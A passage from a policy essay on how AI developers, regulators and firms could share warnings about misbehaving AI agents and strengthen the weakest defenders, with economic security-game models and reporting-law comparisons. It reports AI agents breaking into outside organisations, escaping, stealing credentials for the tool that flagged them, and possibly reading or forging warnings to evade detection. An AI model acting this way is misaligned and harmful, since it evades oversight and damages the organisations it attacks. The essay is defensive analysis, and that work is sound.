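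The event that starts a reporting deadline therefore matters as much as the deadline's length. California's deadline starts when a developer "discovers" a critical incident. New York's can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. But a state office that received a report on 30 June would have learned that some agents had misbehaved inside OpenAI, and would have had no reason to call Hugging Face.

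OpenAI kept the Medicare breach to itself for 29 days before emailing Services Australia. A 72-hour limit would have cut that to three days, but only if the law required OpenAI to tell the victim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act only require a report to the state. Ordinary data-breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that lost the data, which may not know about the loss.

The earlier calculation with five imaginary defenders gives a rough estimate of how fast a warning has to be. The table treats each deadline as the average time a warning takes and assumes, as before, that the AI's next attack takes 13 hours on average. It also assumes that the regulator passes on every report instantly and that everyone acts on it, which makes the laws look much more effective than they would be.

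| Average time for a warning | Where the figure comes from | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | | 44.3% |
| 15 days | SB 53 | 43.4% |
| 5 days | EU code, cybersecurity breach | 41.8% |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act | 40.6% |
| 48 hours | California's November recommendation | 39.4% |
| 24 hours | Both state laws, when lives are at risk | 36.9% |
| 6 hours | No law on this list | 32.6% |
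| Instant | A perfect alarm | 30% |

A report filed after 15 days is of almost no use for warning other defenders, though it can still serve SB 53's main purpose, which is to inform lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes it as a way to produce evidence for later policy. California will publish an annual anonymized summary of incidents from 2027, and New York will follow in 2028. These summaries can help developers plan their security, but they can't stop an intrusion already under way.

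### Channels that companies run themselves

The idea that developers should also report to one another dates back to at least 2024, when *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues) proposed that they send safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, seems the natural place for reporting within the industry. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

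The best-documented use of the Forum is against model copying. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using it to spot customers who train rival models on their models' answers. Fierce competitors can therefore exchange indicators when they want to. But the culprit in that case is an outsider who costs all of them money, whereas a company that warns about its own misbehaving model has to name itself. The Forum's membership is also narrow. Most of the organisations that AI agents broke into or misused in 2026 were not large AI developers, and would not have received a warning that stayed inside the Forum.

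Ordinary firms are more likely to belong to an information sharing and analysis centre, where a country's banks or hospitals pool reports of attacks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. Such a centre would be most useful if it connected AI developers with the existing centres, since neither has the other's evidence.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, launched an AI security alliance in July, after the Hugging Face intrusion. KATC, a Louisiana television station, reported that the alliance includes Microsoft and SpaceX and will look at AI that acts on its own and at how companies can defend themselves. An assessor should count an alliance as a warning channel only after seeing who must warn whom, and by when.

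A blog post reaches everyone. OpenAI's post of 21 July prompted Anthropic's search and worked better than any private warning on record. But a post can include few usable indicators, because criminals read it too.

### Warnings between governments

An AI that escapes in one country can rent a server in another, so governments may also need to warn one another. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential reports with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. They recommend that the United States arrange this with Europe and draw on AISI's expertise. They also criticise American state laws that restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about using AI internally.

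China and the United States have a harder problem, because either might take a warning for an accusation or a trick. Even with a telephone line between them, one side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. A better precedent may be the nuclear accident convention that states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges a government to notify other countries at once if an accident may send radiation across their borders, and it lists what the notice must contain, so officials don't have to decide during a crisis whether giving a warning is wise.

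A warning rule for AI would need a trigger as clear as a radiation leak, but an AI intrusion is harder to recognise. Without such a trigger, national computer emergency teams can still warn one another. They already share the addresses of servers involved in ordinary attacks, and they can do so without saying that an AI was responsible or whose it was.

### Why companies keep quiet

The more a company admits, the more embarrassment and legal risk it faces. CalMatters reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attacks, after OpenAI had published long accounts of the main attack. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Reuters reported that OpenAI's legal advisers resisted a wider investigation, which would fit that pattern, though the company denies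 it.

Aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report theirs to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix the problem, and a pilot who reports promptly usually avoids a penalty for an unintentional violation. An AI developer would be harder to keep anonymous, because only a handful of companies train the strongest models.

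Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to sharing warnings than companies sometimes suggest. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. A first warning can also leave out how a model works, since the recipient mostly wants to know what to look for.

Companies worry about antitrust law because it forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm customers. According to the Hindustan Times, uncertainty about the law has limited even the sharing of information about model copying. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The suit concerns the pace of development, not security warnings, but cautious lawyers may now prefer that rivals talk less about any subject.

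People disagree about whether this requires a change in the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack for defensive purposes. A report that a model tends to lie to its supervisors fits that description much less well than a server name or a stolen account does. The protection has also been precarious, since Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it for months at a time.

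There is also no agreement on what deserves a warning. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that the AI community "does not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment", and that OpenAI was drafting one. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, found no framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. Google's two months of silence about its Gemini model came the following summer.

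Defining a reportable incident can take years. In 2022 Congress told operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed that nobody had settled which incidents count. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) proposes a scale for AI incidents, from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (a fundamental failure of control), and places the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at level 2. It also finds that each organisation disclosed a different amount of detail.

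A scale like this helps decide whom to alert, but sorting every incident by level would be slow. In May 2026 METR documented 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Few of those would justify warning a bank. A simpler rule for urgent warnings would depend only on whether the AI has touched a system that belongs to somebody else.

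### When sharing pays

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, analyses the incentives of two firms that share their security findings. In the model, each firm benefits from part of what the other spends on security, so it spends less itself. Sharing may leave both firms safer or less safe, depending on how much they cut back, but either can reach the same level of security for less money than it could without sharing.

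A firm can spend less on protection by receiving warnings without sending any. In an invented example, two firms each want ten units of protection, and when one shares what it learns, the other gains half a unit for every unit the first buys. Without sharing, each buys ten. If both share, each buys 6.67 and gets the other 3.33 from its partner. If the first firm stops sharing but still receives its partner's information, the partner has to buy ten, which gives the first firm five, so the first firm buys only five.

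| | Second firm shares | Second firm keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| First firm shares | Each spends 6.67 | First spends 10, second spends 5 |
| First firm keeps quiet | First spends 5, second spends 10 | Each spends 10 |

Keeping quiet is never worse for a firm than sharing, and it is better whenever the other firm shares. If sharing itself has any cost, such as a lawyer's bill, both firms end up keeping quiet and spending ten. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing arrangements need some incentive to stop this free-riding.

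Exclusion is one such incentive. A firm expelled from the club for contributing nothing spends 10 instead of 6.67, so sharing information is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.33. That should be enough to get firms to share routine indicators, but probably not to persuade a developer whose one important warning would be that its own model had attacked a government.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They assumed that better security attracts customers, and found that sharing and investment then encourage each other, and that when one firm does more, its rival does too. The benefits were larger for big firms and in markets where customers can easily switch between similar products. AI developers are big and sell similar products, and their exchange of information about model copying works much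 as Gal-Or and Ghose predicted, since every member loses customers to the copies.

Warnings about a developer's own AI seem closer to the free-riding case, because the developer that sends the warning bears the embarrassment while others get the protection. Customers could change that by refusing to buy from a developer that had concealed an incident, but only if they found out about the incident.

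### The case against telling everyone

False alarms take up a lot of time when every member receives them. Suppose a sharing centre has 1,000 members, each sends all the others one mistaken warning a year, and a recipient needs 15 minutes to dismiss it. The members would spend about 250,000 hours a year on false alarms, the full-time work of about 140 people. If each mistaken warning went to only the ten members most likely to be affected, they would spend 2,500 hours.

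Wide circulation also causes leaks. Microsoft gives selected security companies early notice of flaws in its products so they can prepare protection. In 2012, attack code for a Windows flaw appeared publicly soon after the fix, and Microsoft expelled a Chinese company from the program for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Recipients of a warning about AI agents might also be tempted to copy the method it describes, or to use the news against a competitor.

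A misaligned AI may read the warnings. OpenAI's agents got hold of credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm against them. Many companies also give AI agents access to email and internal chat, or use them to sort security alerts. An AI that reads a warning about itself can change its servers and account names, which makes the indicators in the warning useless. It could also forge warnings to distract from the real one or to get a rival system shut down.

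These are reasons to warn only a few recipients in the first hours, but they are weaker reasons for secrecy afterwards, because the volunteers who found the German wiki and its successors used only public information.

### A warning that somebody could use

The first message should therefore be brief and go to people who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that companies send regulators a simple notice while still dealing with an incident and a fuller report later. METR also wants quick, narrow findings first, since a full investigation may take months. Here is what Hugging Face might have sent after cutting off the agents on 13 July, using details it eventually found.

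| Part of the warning | What Hugging Face might have written |
|---|---|
| What happened | An intruder, apparently many AI agents, ran commands on our servers from 16:07 UTC on 11 July to 14:14 on 13 July |
| Is it over? | We have cut it off here. It may still be running elsewhere |
| What to look for | The name of a package server found in the intruder's files, and its account on an outside storage service |
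| What to do | Search your records for both. If you recognise either, pause any AI agents connected with it and ring us |
| How sure we are | Certain about the intrusion. We don't know whose AI it is |
| Who may read this | Named security staff only. Do not put it into email, chat or any AI tool |
| Contact | A telephone number that somebody answers day and night |

OpenAI would have recognised the name of its own server. If Hugging Face had found the name in time to send the message within six hours, OpenAI could have begun to stop its agents almost six days sooner than it did.

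The message leaves out the stolen credentials and how the agents broke in. A software flaw should be reported privately to the software's maker, as OpenAI did with JFrog, and disclosed to everyone else when the fix is released. Companies can compare stolen credentials by running each one through the same one-way calculation and exchanging only the results, which match if the credentials match but can't be turned back into them. This is safe for long random keys but not for ordinary passwords, because a thief could run the calculation on millions of guesses.

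Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, so it would have had to send the message to the security desk of every large AI developer, a few dozen people at most. The owners of the storage service and of any other system the agents had used should get it too, since they can preserve evidence or close an account. A sector's information-sharing centre needs only the indicators. A regulator can have a copy but should have no right to delay the message.

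If a developer is the first to notice an attack, it can stop its own AI without asking anyone. It should then tell the victims before it has finished investigating. A one-sentence warning with a date would have let Services Australia start looking weeks earlier.

Six hours is a demanding limit, but European rules already require banks to tell their regulator about an incident within four hours of classing it as major. To meet the six-hour limit, companies would have to prepare beforehand. Lawyers would approve the form, so that staff only have to fill it in. Recipients would ring back on a number they already hold, to check that an AI hadn't sent the message, and would need somebody on duty at weekends.

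## Deciding whether to strengthen the weakest defender or share warnings first

Even a perfect alarm doesn't help the first victim, which will be the laxest defender if the AI can choose. Money and political attention are limited, so someone has to choose whether to spend them first on warnings or on that defender's security. Improving its security depends on why it is lax. Often, better security would cost the defender more than it would gain.

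### Why a lax defender stays lax

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Hal Varian works out how much effort two defenders choose when they jointly keep a system running. Each unit of effort costs a defender *c*, and the defender gains *v* if the system works. If only their total effort matters, the defender with the higher *v*/*c* does all the work. If the system is only as strong as its weakest link, the defender with the lower *v*/*c* sets the level, and the other matches it but does no more, because any further effort would be wasted.

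In an invented example, a large developer and a small contractor each gain $10 million if the system works. Each puts in an effort between 0 and 1, and the system works with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)², where *x* is the lower of the two efforts. A full unit of effort costs the developer $2 million but would cost the contractor $10 million, because the contractor has no security staff.

| Effort by both | System works | Developer's net gain | Contractor's net gain | Total |
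|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the contractor's choice | 75% | $6.5 million | $2.5 million | $9.0 million |
| 0.7, the best for both together | 91% | $7.7 million | $2.1 million | $9.8 million |
| 0.9, the developer's choice | 99% | $8.1 million | $0.9 million | $9.0 million |

The contractor stops at 0.5, and improving the developer's own security won't help. But if the contractor moved to 0.7, the developer would gain $1.2 million and the contractor would lose $0.4 million. The developer could pay the contractor $0.8 million to improve, leaving each $0.4 million better off.

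Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they gain members, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. If all the members are identical, group size makes no difference.

If the contractor had to compensate the developer in full for every failure, the developer would have no reason to make any effort itself. Varian therefore favours a standard of due care, under which a defender pays for the other's losses only if it falls short of the standard. In the example, a standard of 0.7 would lead both to choose 0.7. The public would want a higher standard, because a takeover would harm far more people than the two firms.

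### When a neighbour can undo the spending

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta, in a bag that nobody inspected when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

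The same reasoning applies to two firms with connected networks. In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, a firm without security has a 20% chance of a direct break-in and a 10% chance of one spreading from an unprotected neighbour. Either would cost it $1,000, and a second break-in would do no further damage. Security costs $185 and stops only direct break-ins. The table gives each firm's expected cost.

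| | Second firm invests | Second firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First firm invests | Each pays $185 | First pays $285, second pays $200 |
| First firm doesn't | First pays $200, second pays $285 | Each pays $280 |

Security saves a firm $200 if its neighbour is secure, but only $180 if it isn't, since an intruder may get in through the neighbour anyway. At a price of $185, each firm will invest if it expects the other to, and otherwise won't. Both firms can therefore be stuck paying $280 each when they could be paying $185.

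Security is worth less to a firm the more unprotected neighbours it has. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computer networks, the same security is worth about $77 to a firm with nine unprotected neighbours and about $1 to a firm with 49. A firm may therefore neglect its security because the firms around it are insecure.

A $6 subsidy to one of the two firms would make investing worthwhile for it whatever the other did, and the other would then invest without a subsidy. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping among firms that differ. Tipping doesn't work on a firm whose own losses would be smaller than the cost of security, and the owner of a stepping stone is often in that position. Somebody else has to pay the difference or force the firm to act.

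### Security games with several defenders

Neither model so far has an attacker that chooses its victim. *Multidefender Security Games*, by Jian Lou, Andrew Smith and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, adds one.

One attacker faces *n* defenders, each with a single target. The defenders move first. Each chooses the probability *q* that its target will be protected if attacked, and loses *cq* by providing that protection. The attacker sees these choices and attacks the least protected target, breaking ties at random. If the attack succeeds, the target's owner loses a further *v*. The attacked defender therefore expects to lose *cq* + (1 − *q*)*v*, and each other defender loses only *cq*.

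Suppose there are two firms, *v* is $10 million, and *c* is $6 million. Both firms start at 50% protection, and then each tries to avoid being the weaker one.

| Protection of first and second firm | AI attacks | AI's chance | First firm's expected cost | Second firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Either | 50% | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 60% and 50% | Second | 50% | $3.6 million | $8.0 million |
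| 60% and 70% | First | 40% | $7.6 million | $4.2 million |
| 100% and 100% | Either | 0% | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |

Hardening its defenses saves the first firm $1.9 million but costs the second firm $2.5 million. The AI attacks the second firm instead, so its chance of success falls only when that firm responds.

Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik prove that if *v* is at least as large as *c*, this race has one stable end, or equilibrium, in which every defender protects its target fully. They regard this as wasteful. The two firms spend $12 million to prevent a single attack that would have cost them $10 million, and ten such firms would spend $60 million to prevent the same loss. In a more general version, where defenders bear some losses even when nobody attacks them, the waste levels off as the number of defenders grows.

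But this counts only the defenders' own money. If the targets are copies of a dangerous model's weights, the public benefits greatly from the firms' overspending, because their race cuts the AI's chance of success from 50% to zero.

The race doesn't get that far if the defenders have too little to lose. When *v* is smaller than *c*, there is no equilibrium, and the nearest thing to one is for each defender to protect its target with probability *v*/*c*. A contractor that would lose $1 million from a break-in but would have to pay $4 million for full protection would protect itself about a quarter of the time. Many organisations that guard something far more valuable to others than to themselves seem to be in this position.

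Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik also simulated networks of 64 targets in which a successful attack could spread, and found that having more defenders didn't always make security worse. When attacks spread easily, defenders tended to spend too little. The worst results came when a moderate number of defenders each controlled several targets. Security was often close to the best possible level when every target had its own defender. On maps of real power networks, splitting up control led to overspending more often.

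Hardening diverts an attacker only if the attacker can see it. Kunreuther and Heal explain that a burglar alarm with a sign outside sends burglars to the neighbours, whereas Lojack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars, deters thieves from stealing any car because they can't tell which cars have one. They cite an estimate that Lojack's buyers receive less than 10% of its benefit to society. Companies will similarly buy too few hidden traps, such as fake credentials that trigger an alert when used, so these are worth subsidising.

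### Defenders who guard the same thing

Several organisations may watch the same package registry or cloud service. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) models a similar situation, in which any defender can guard any target. Each defender spreads a limited number of guards over the targets, and the attacker then picks the target that suits it best. Every defender gains if an attack fails and loses if it succeeds, by amounts that vary with the defender and the target. An exact equilibrium may not exist, because a tiny change in protection can send the attacker to a different target. But there is always an approximate equilibrium, in which no defender can gain more than a very small amount by changing its plan.

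Defenders who don't coordinate waste effort by guarding the same place at the same time. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two patrols that each visit a target half the time, at random. At least one is there 75% of the time. By taking turns, they could cover it all the time. Two security teams watching the same registry could close a 25% gap in the same way, without hiring anyone.

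Defenders find it harder to agree on a rota when there are many targets. Each wants the group to protect the targets it values most, and may misstate its preferences to get that result. For three or more targets, Gan and colleagues prove that no rule for allocating guards can both make honest reporting each defender's best strategy and guarantee every defender at least what it would get in the worst uncoordinated equilibrium. If honesty is not a concern, a rule can provide that guarantee and also be efficient. A coordinator that can inspect the defenders' systems, as a regulator might, therefore has an advantage over a voluntary group. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) considers a coordinator that covers part of a defender's losses at chosen targets so that the defender concentrates on guarding other targets.

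### What each remedy does to the AI's chances

The five imaginary defenders, of whom the laxest gives the AI a 30% chance, allow a rough comparison of the remedies.

| Remedy | AI needs any one asset | AI needs any two | AI needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 7.2% | 1.5 in a million |
| Warnings that work half the time | 34.7% | 4.4% | 1.5 in a million |
| A perfect alarm | 30% | 3% | 1.5 in a million |
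| A standard, or help, that cuts the laxest defender's figure to 10% | 28.4% | 3.4% | 0.5 in a million |
| A check that every attack must pass, which stops the AI for good half the time | 22.1% | 3.6% | 0.75 in a million |
| The laxest defender gives up its asset | 20.4% | 1.6% | 5 in a million, if another defender takes the asset over |
| Warnings that work half the time, plus the standard or help | 16.1% | 1.8% | 0.5 in a million |

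If the AI needs only one asset, cutting the laxest defender's figure from 30% to 18% helps as much as warnings that work half the time, and cutting it to 12% helps as much as a perfect alarm. Few groups of companies will ever have a perfect alarm, but a careless firm can often improve a lot through ordinary measures. If the AI needs two assets, the laxest defender's figure has to fall further, to 15% to match warnings that work half the time and to 8% to match a perfect alarm.

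Warnings and strengthening also work better together. When the AI needs only one asset, warnings alone reduce its chance of success by 9.6 percentage points and strengthening alone reduces it by 15.9, but doing both reduces it by 28.2. Warnings help more when the first victim is likely to survive long enough to send one.

### What to do first when one asset is enough

If hardware is easy to get, a copy of a powerful model's weights might be enough for the AI. In that case, the first step should be to reduce the number of organisations that hold a copy. Deleting an unneeded copy takes little effort, and a deleted copy can't be stolen if security later lapses.

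Minimum standards for the remaining holders come next. They need inspectors, because a lax firm has an incentive to claim that it complies. They also have to cover everyone who holds the asset, or the AI will target the laxest holder they leave out. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could enforce a standard without a new law. In their example, airlines could refuse transferred bags from any airline that didn't screen them. AI developers could likewise refuse to give a shared testing contractor, such as Irregular, early access until it passed an inspection. In September 2026 Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relayed a report that the three companies were working on a standards body. Such a body would have little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights and needs nothing from the others.

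Some firms will need a financial incentive as well as rules, and insurance can provide one if it is organised properly. In the two-firm example, an insurer that covers only one firm would cut that firm's premium by $180 for installing security, which is less than the $185 cost. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to invest and cut each premium by $200. But insurance can also make firms careless, because they know the insurer will pay for a break-in, and no insurer could compensate people for a takeover.

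Lawsuits are a weaker incentive because a court has to know where the intruder came from. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months to trace the bag that carried the Lockerbie bomb. It took four months to attribute the RubyGems attack.

This assumes that somebody knows which defender is the laxest. If an assessor picks the second-laxest by mistake and cuts its figure by two-thirds, the AI's chance falls only from 44.3% to 40.2%. Sharing warnings doesn't require that knowledge, and companies can agree on a form for them and exchange telephone numbers in a few weeks. They should do that straight away, without letting it delay work on the laxest defender.

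### What to do first when the AI needs several

If the AI needs two or three assets, warnings deserve a higher priority, because detecting the AI at one step can let defenders stop the next. Checks at points the AI can't avoid also deserve a higher priority. A cloud provider could verify who is renting a very large number of chips. A package registry could hold new uploads for a few hours while it scans them. A short hold would probably have protected most of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package before PyPI removed it.

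This kind of check protects careless customers as well as careful ones, but it works only if the AI has no other route. An AI that can run on hacked servers doesn't need to rent any. The organisation doing the checking is also a tempting target, because an AI that controlled a software registry could reach everyone who installs from it.

If the AI needs all five assets, halving its chance against any one defender halves its total chance. The best investment is then the cheapest such improvement, even at a defender that is already strict. Warnings help here mainly by stopping second attempts. Moving the laxest defender's asset to a stricter defender is harmful, because a single break-in would then give the AI two of the assets it needs.

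### One AI project or several

The most drastic way to have fewer holders is to let a single project build the most powerful AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea for the West. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.)

A single project would have no lax Western rivals and less reason to hurry. It would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, and it could draw on government protection. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

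On the other hand, a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it had enough staff and buildings, it could even be easier to break into than several smaller projects. China might respond by speeding up its own work. Forethought also points out that competitors scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and that a single project would leave fewer outside experts able to expose wrongdoing. It tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power that a small group might seize permanent control. It is very unsure of this, but thinks people who confidently favour centralising should be less confident.

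Whether several projects are safer than one depends heavily on whether rivals could stop an AI that had escaped. Suppose each of three projects has an independent 5% chance of letting a misaligned AI out. The chance that at least one gets out is 14.3%. If the other projects and their AIs would stop it half the time, the chance of an escape that nobody stops is about 7.1%. A single project with no rivals would be safer only if its chance of an escape were below 7.1%. People who think attacking is much easier than defending expect rivals to stop almost no escapes. If they are right, a single project is safer as long as its chance of an escape is below about 14.3%.

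The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. Anthropic searched its records because a competitor had disclosed an escape, and a single project would have no competitor to learn from. But OpenAI's teams failed to pass on warnings to one another, so merging companies wouldn't guarantee that information moved faster.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralising is wise, but lists what a government project would need to do it safely. The list includes a board with legal power to block new training, a team that measures risk separately from those who manage it, a protected way for staff to dissent, and a right for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. Urgent findings would travel by a system modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and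 a half hours to less than one. These measures would replace some of what rivals provide, but the project's leaders might later be able to ignore them. Forethought has seen no convincing plan for making a project keep to its checks and balances once it has become enormously powerful.

Politicians and commentators now argue openly about nationalising AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to oligarchs, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against state control. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both want more state involvement, but neither mentions nationalisation. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and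 Anthropic* reports that the government might buy shares in the two companies, as it did with Intel, where it got no board seat. Such a purchase would not change the number of developers or improve their security.

Even a successful Western project would not control Chinese developers or published model weights, and it would not protect a careless hospital or bank. It would help most if a few Western developers had the only models capable of a takeover, and much less once others caught up.

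Forethought mentions a compromise in which one project trains the model and many companies adapt it and compete to sell access. This would spread some of the power, but if training left the model misaligned in a way nobody noticed, every company's version might be misaligned too.

### Tools that everyone shares

Security software involves a similar choice on a smaller scale. If every defender uses the same product, its maker can fix a flaw for all of them within minutes, including those with no security staff, but it can also spread a mistake just as quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

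Suppose a shared tool halves the AI's chance of breaching each of the five defenders, but has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that lets the AI into all of them.

| Assets the AI needs | Separate tools | Common tool |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 44.3% | 25.5% |
| Any two | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| Any three | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| All five | 1.5 in a million | 2% |

The common tool is better if the AI needs only one or two assets, and worse if it needs three or more. Small firms mostly guard money and passwords that the AI could get elsewhere, so they should generally use the common tool and accept automatic updates. Cloud providers, power companies and leading AI developers guard things the AI may need in combination, so they have good reason not to all rely on the same monitoring software or the same AI model to run it. A supplier can lower the risk by sending each update to a few customers first, although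 the others then wait longer for a fix they may need that day.
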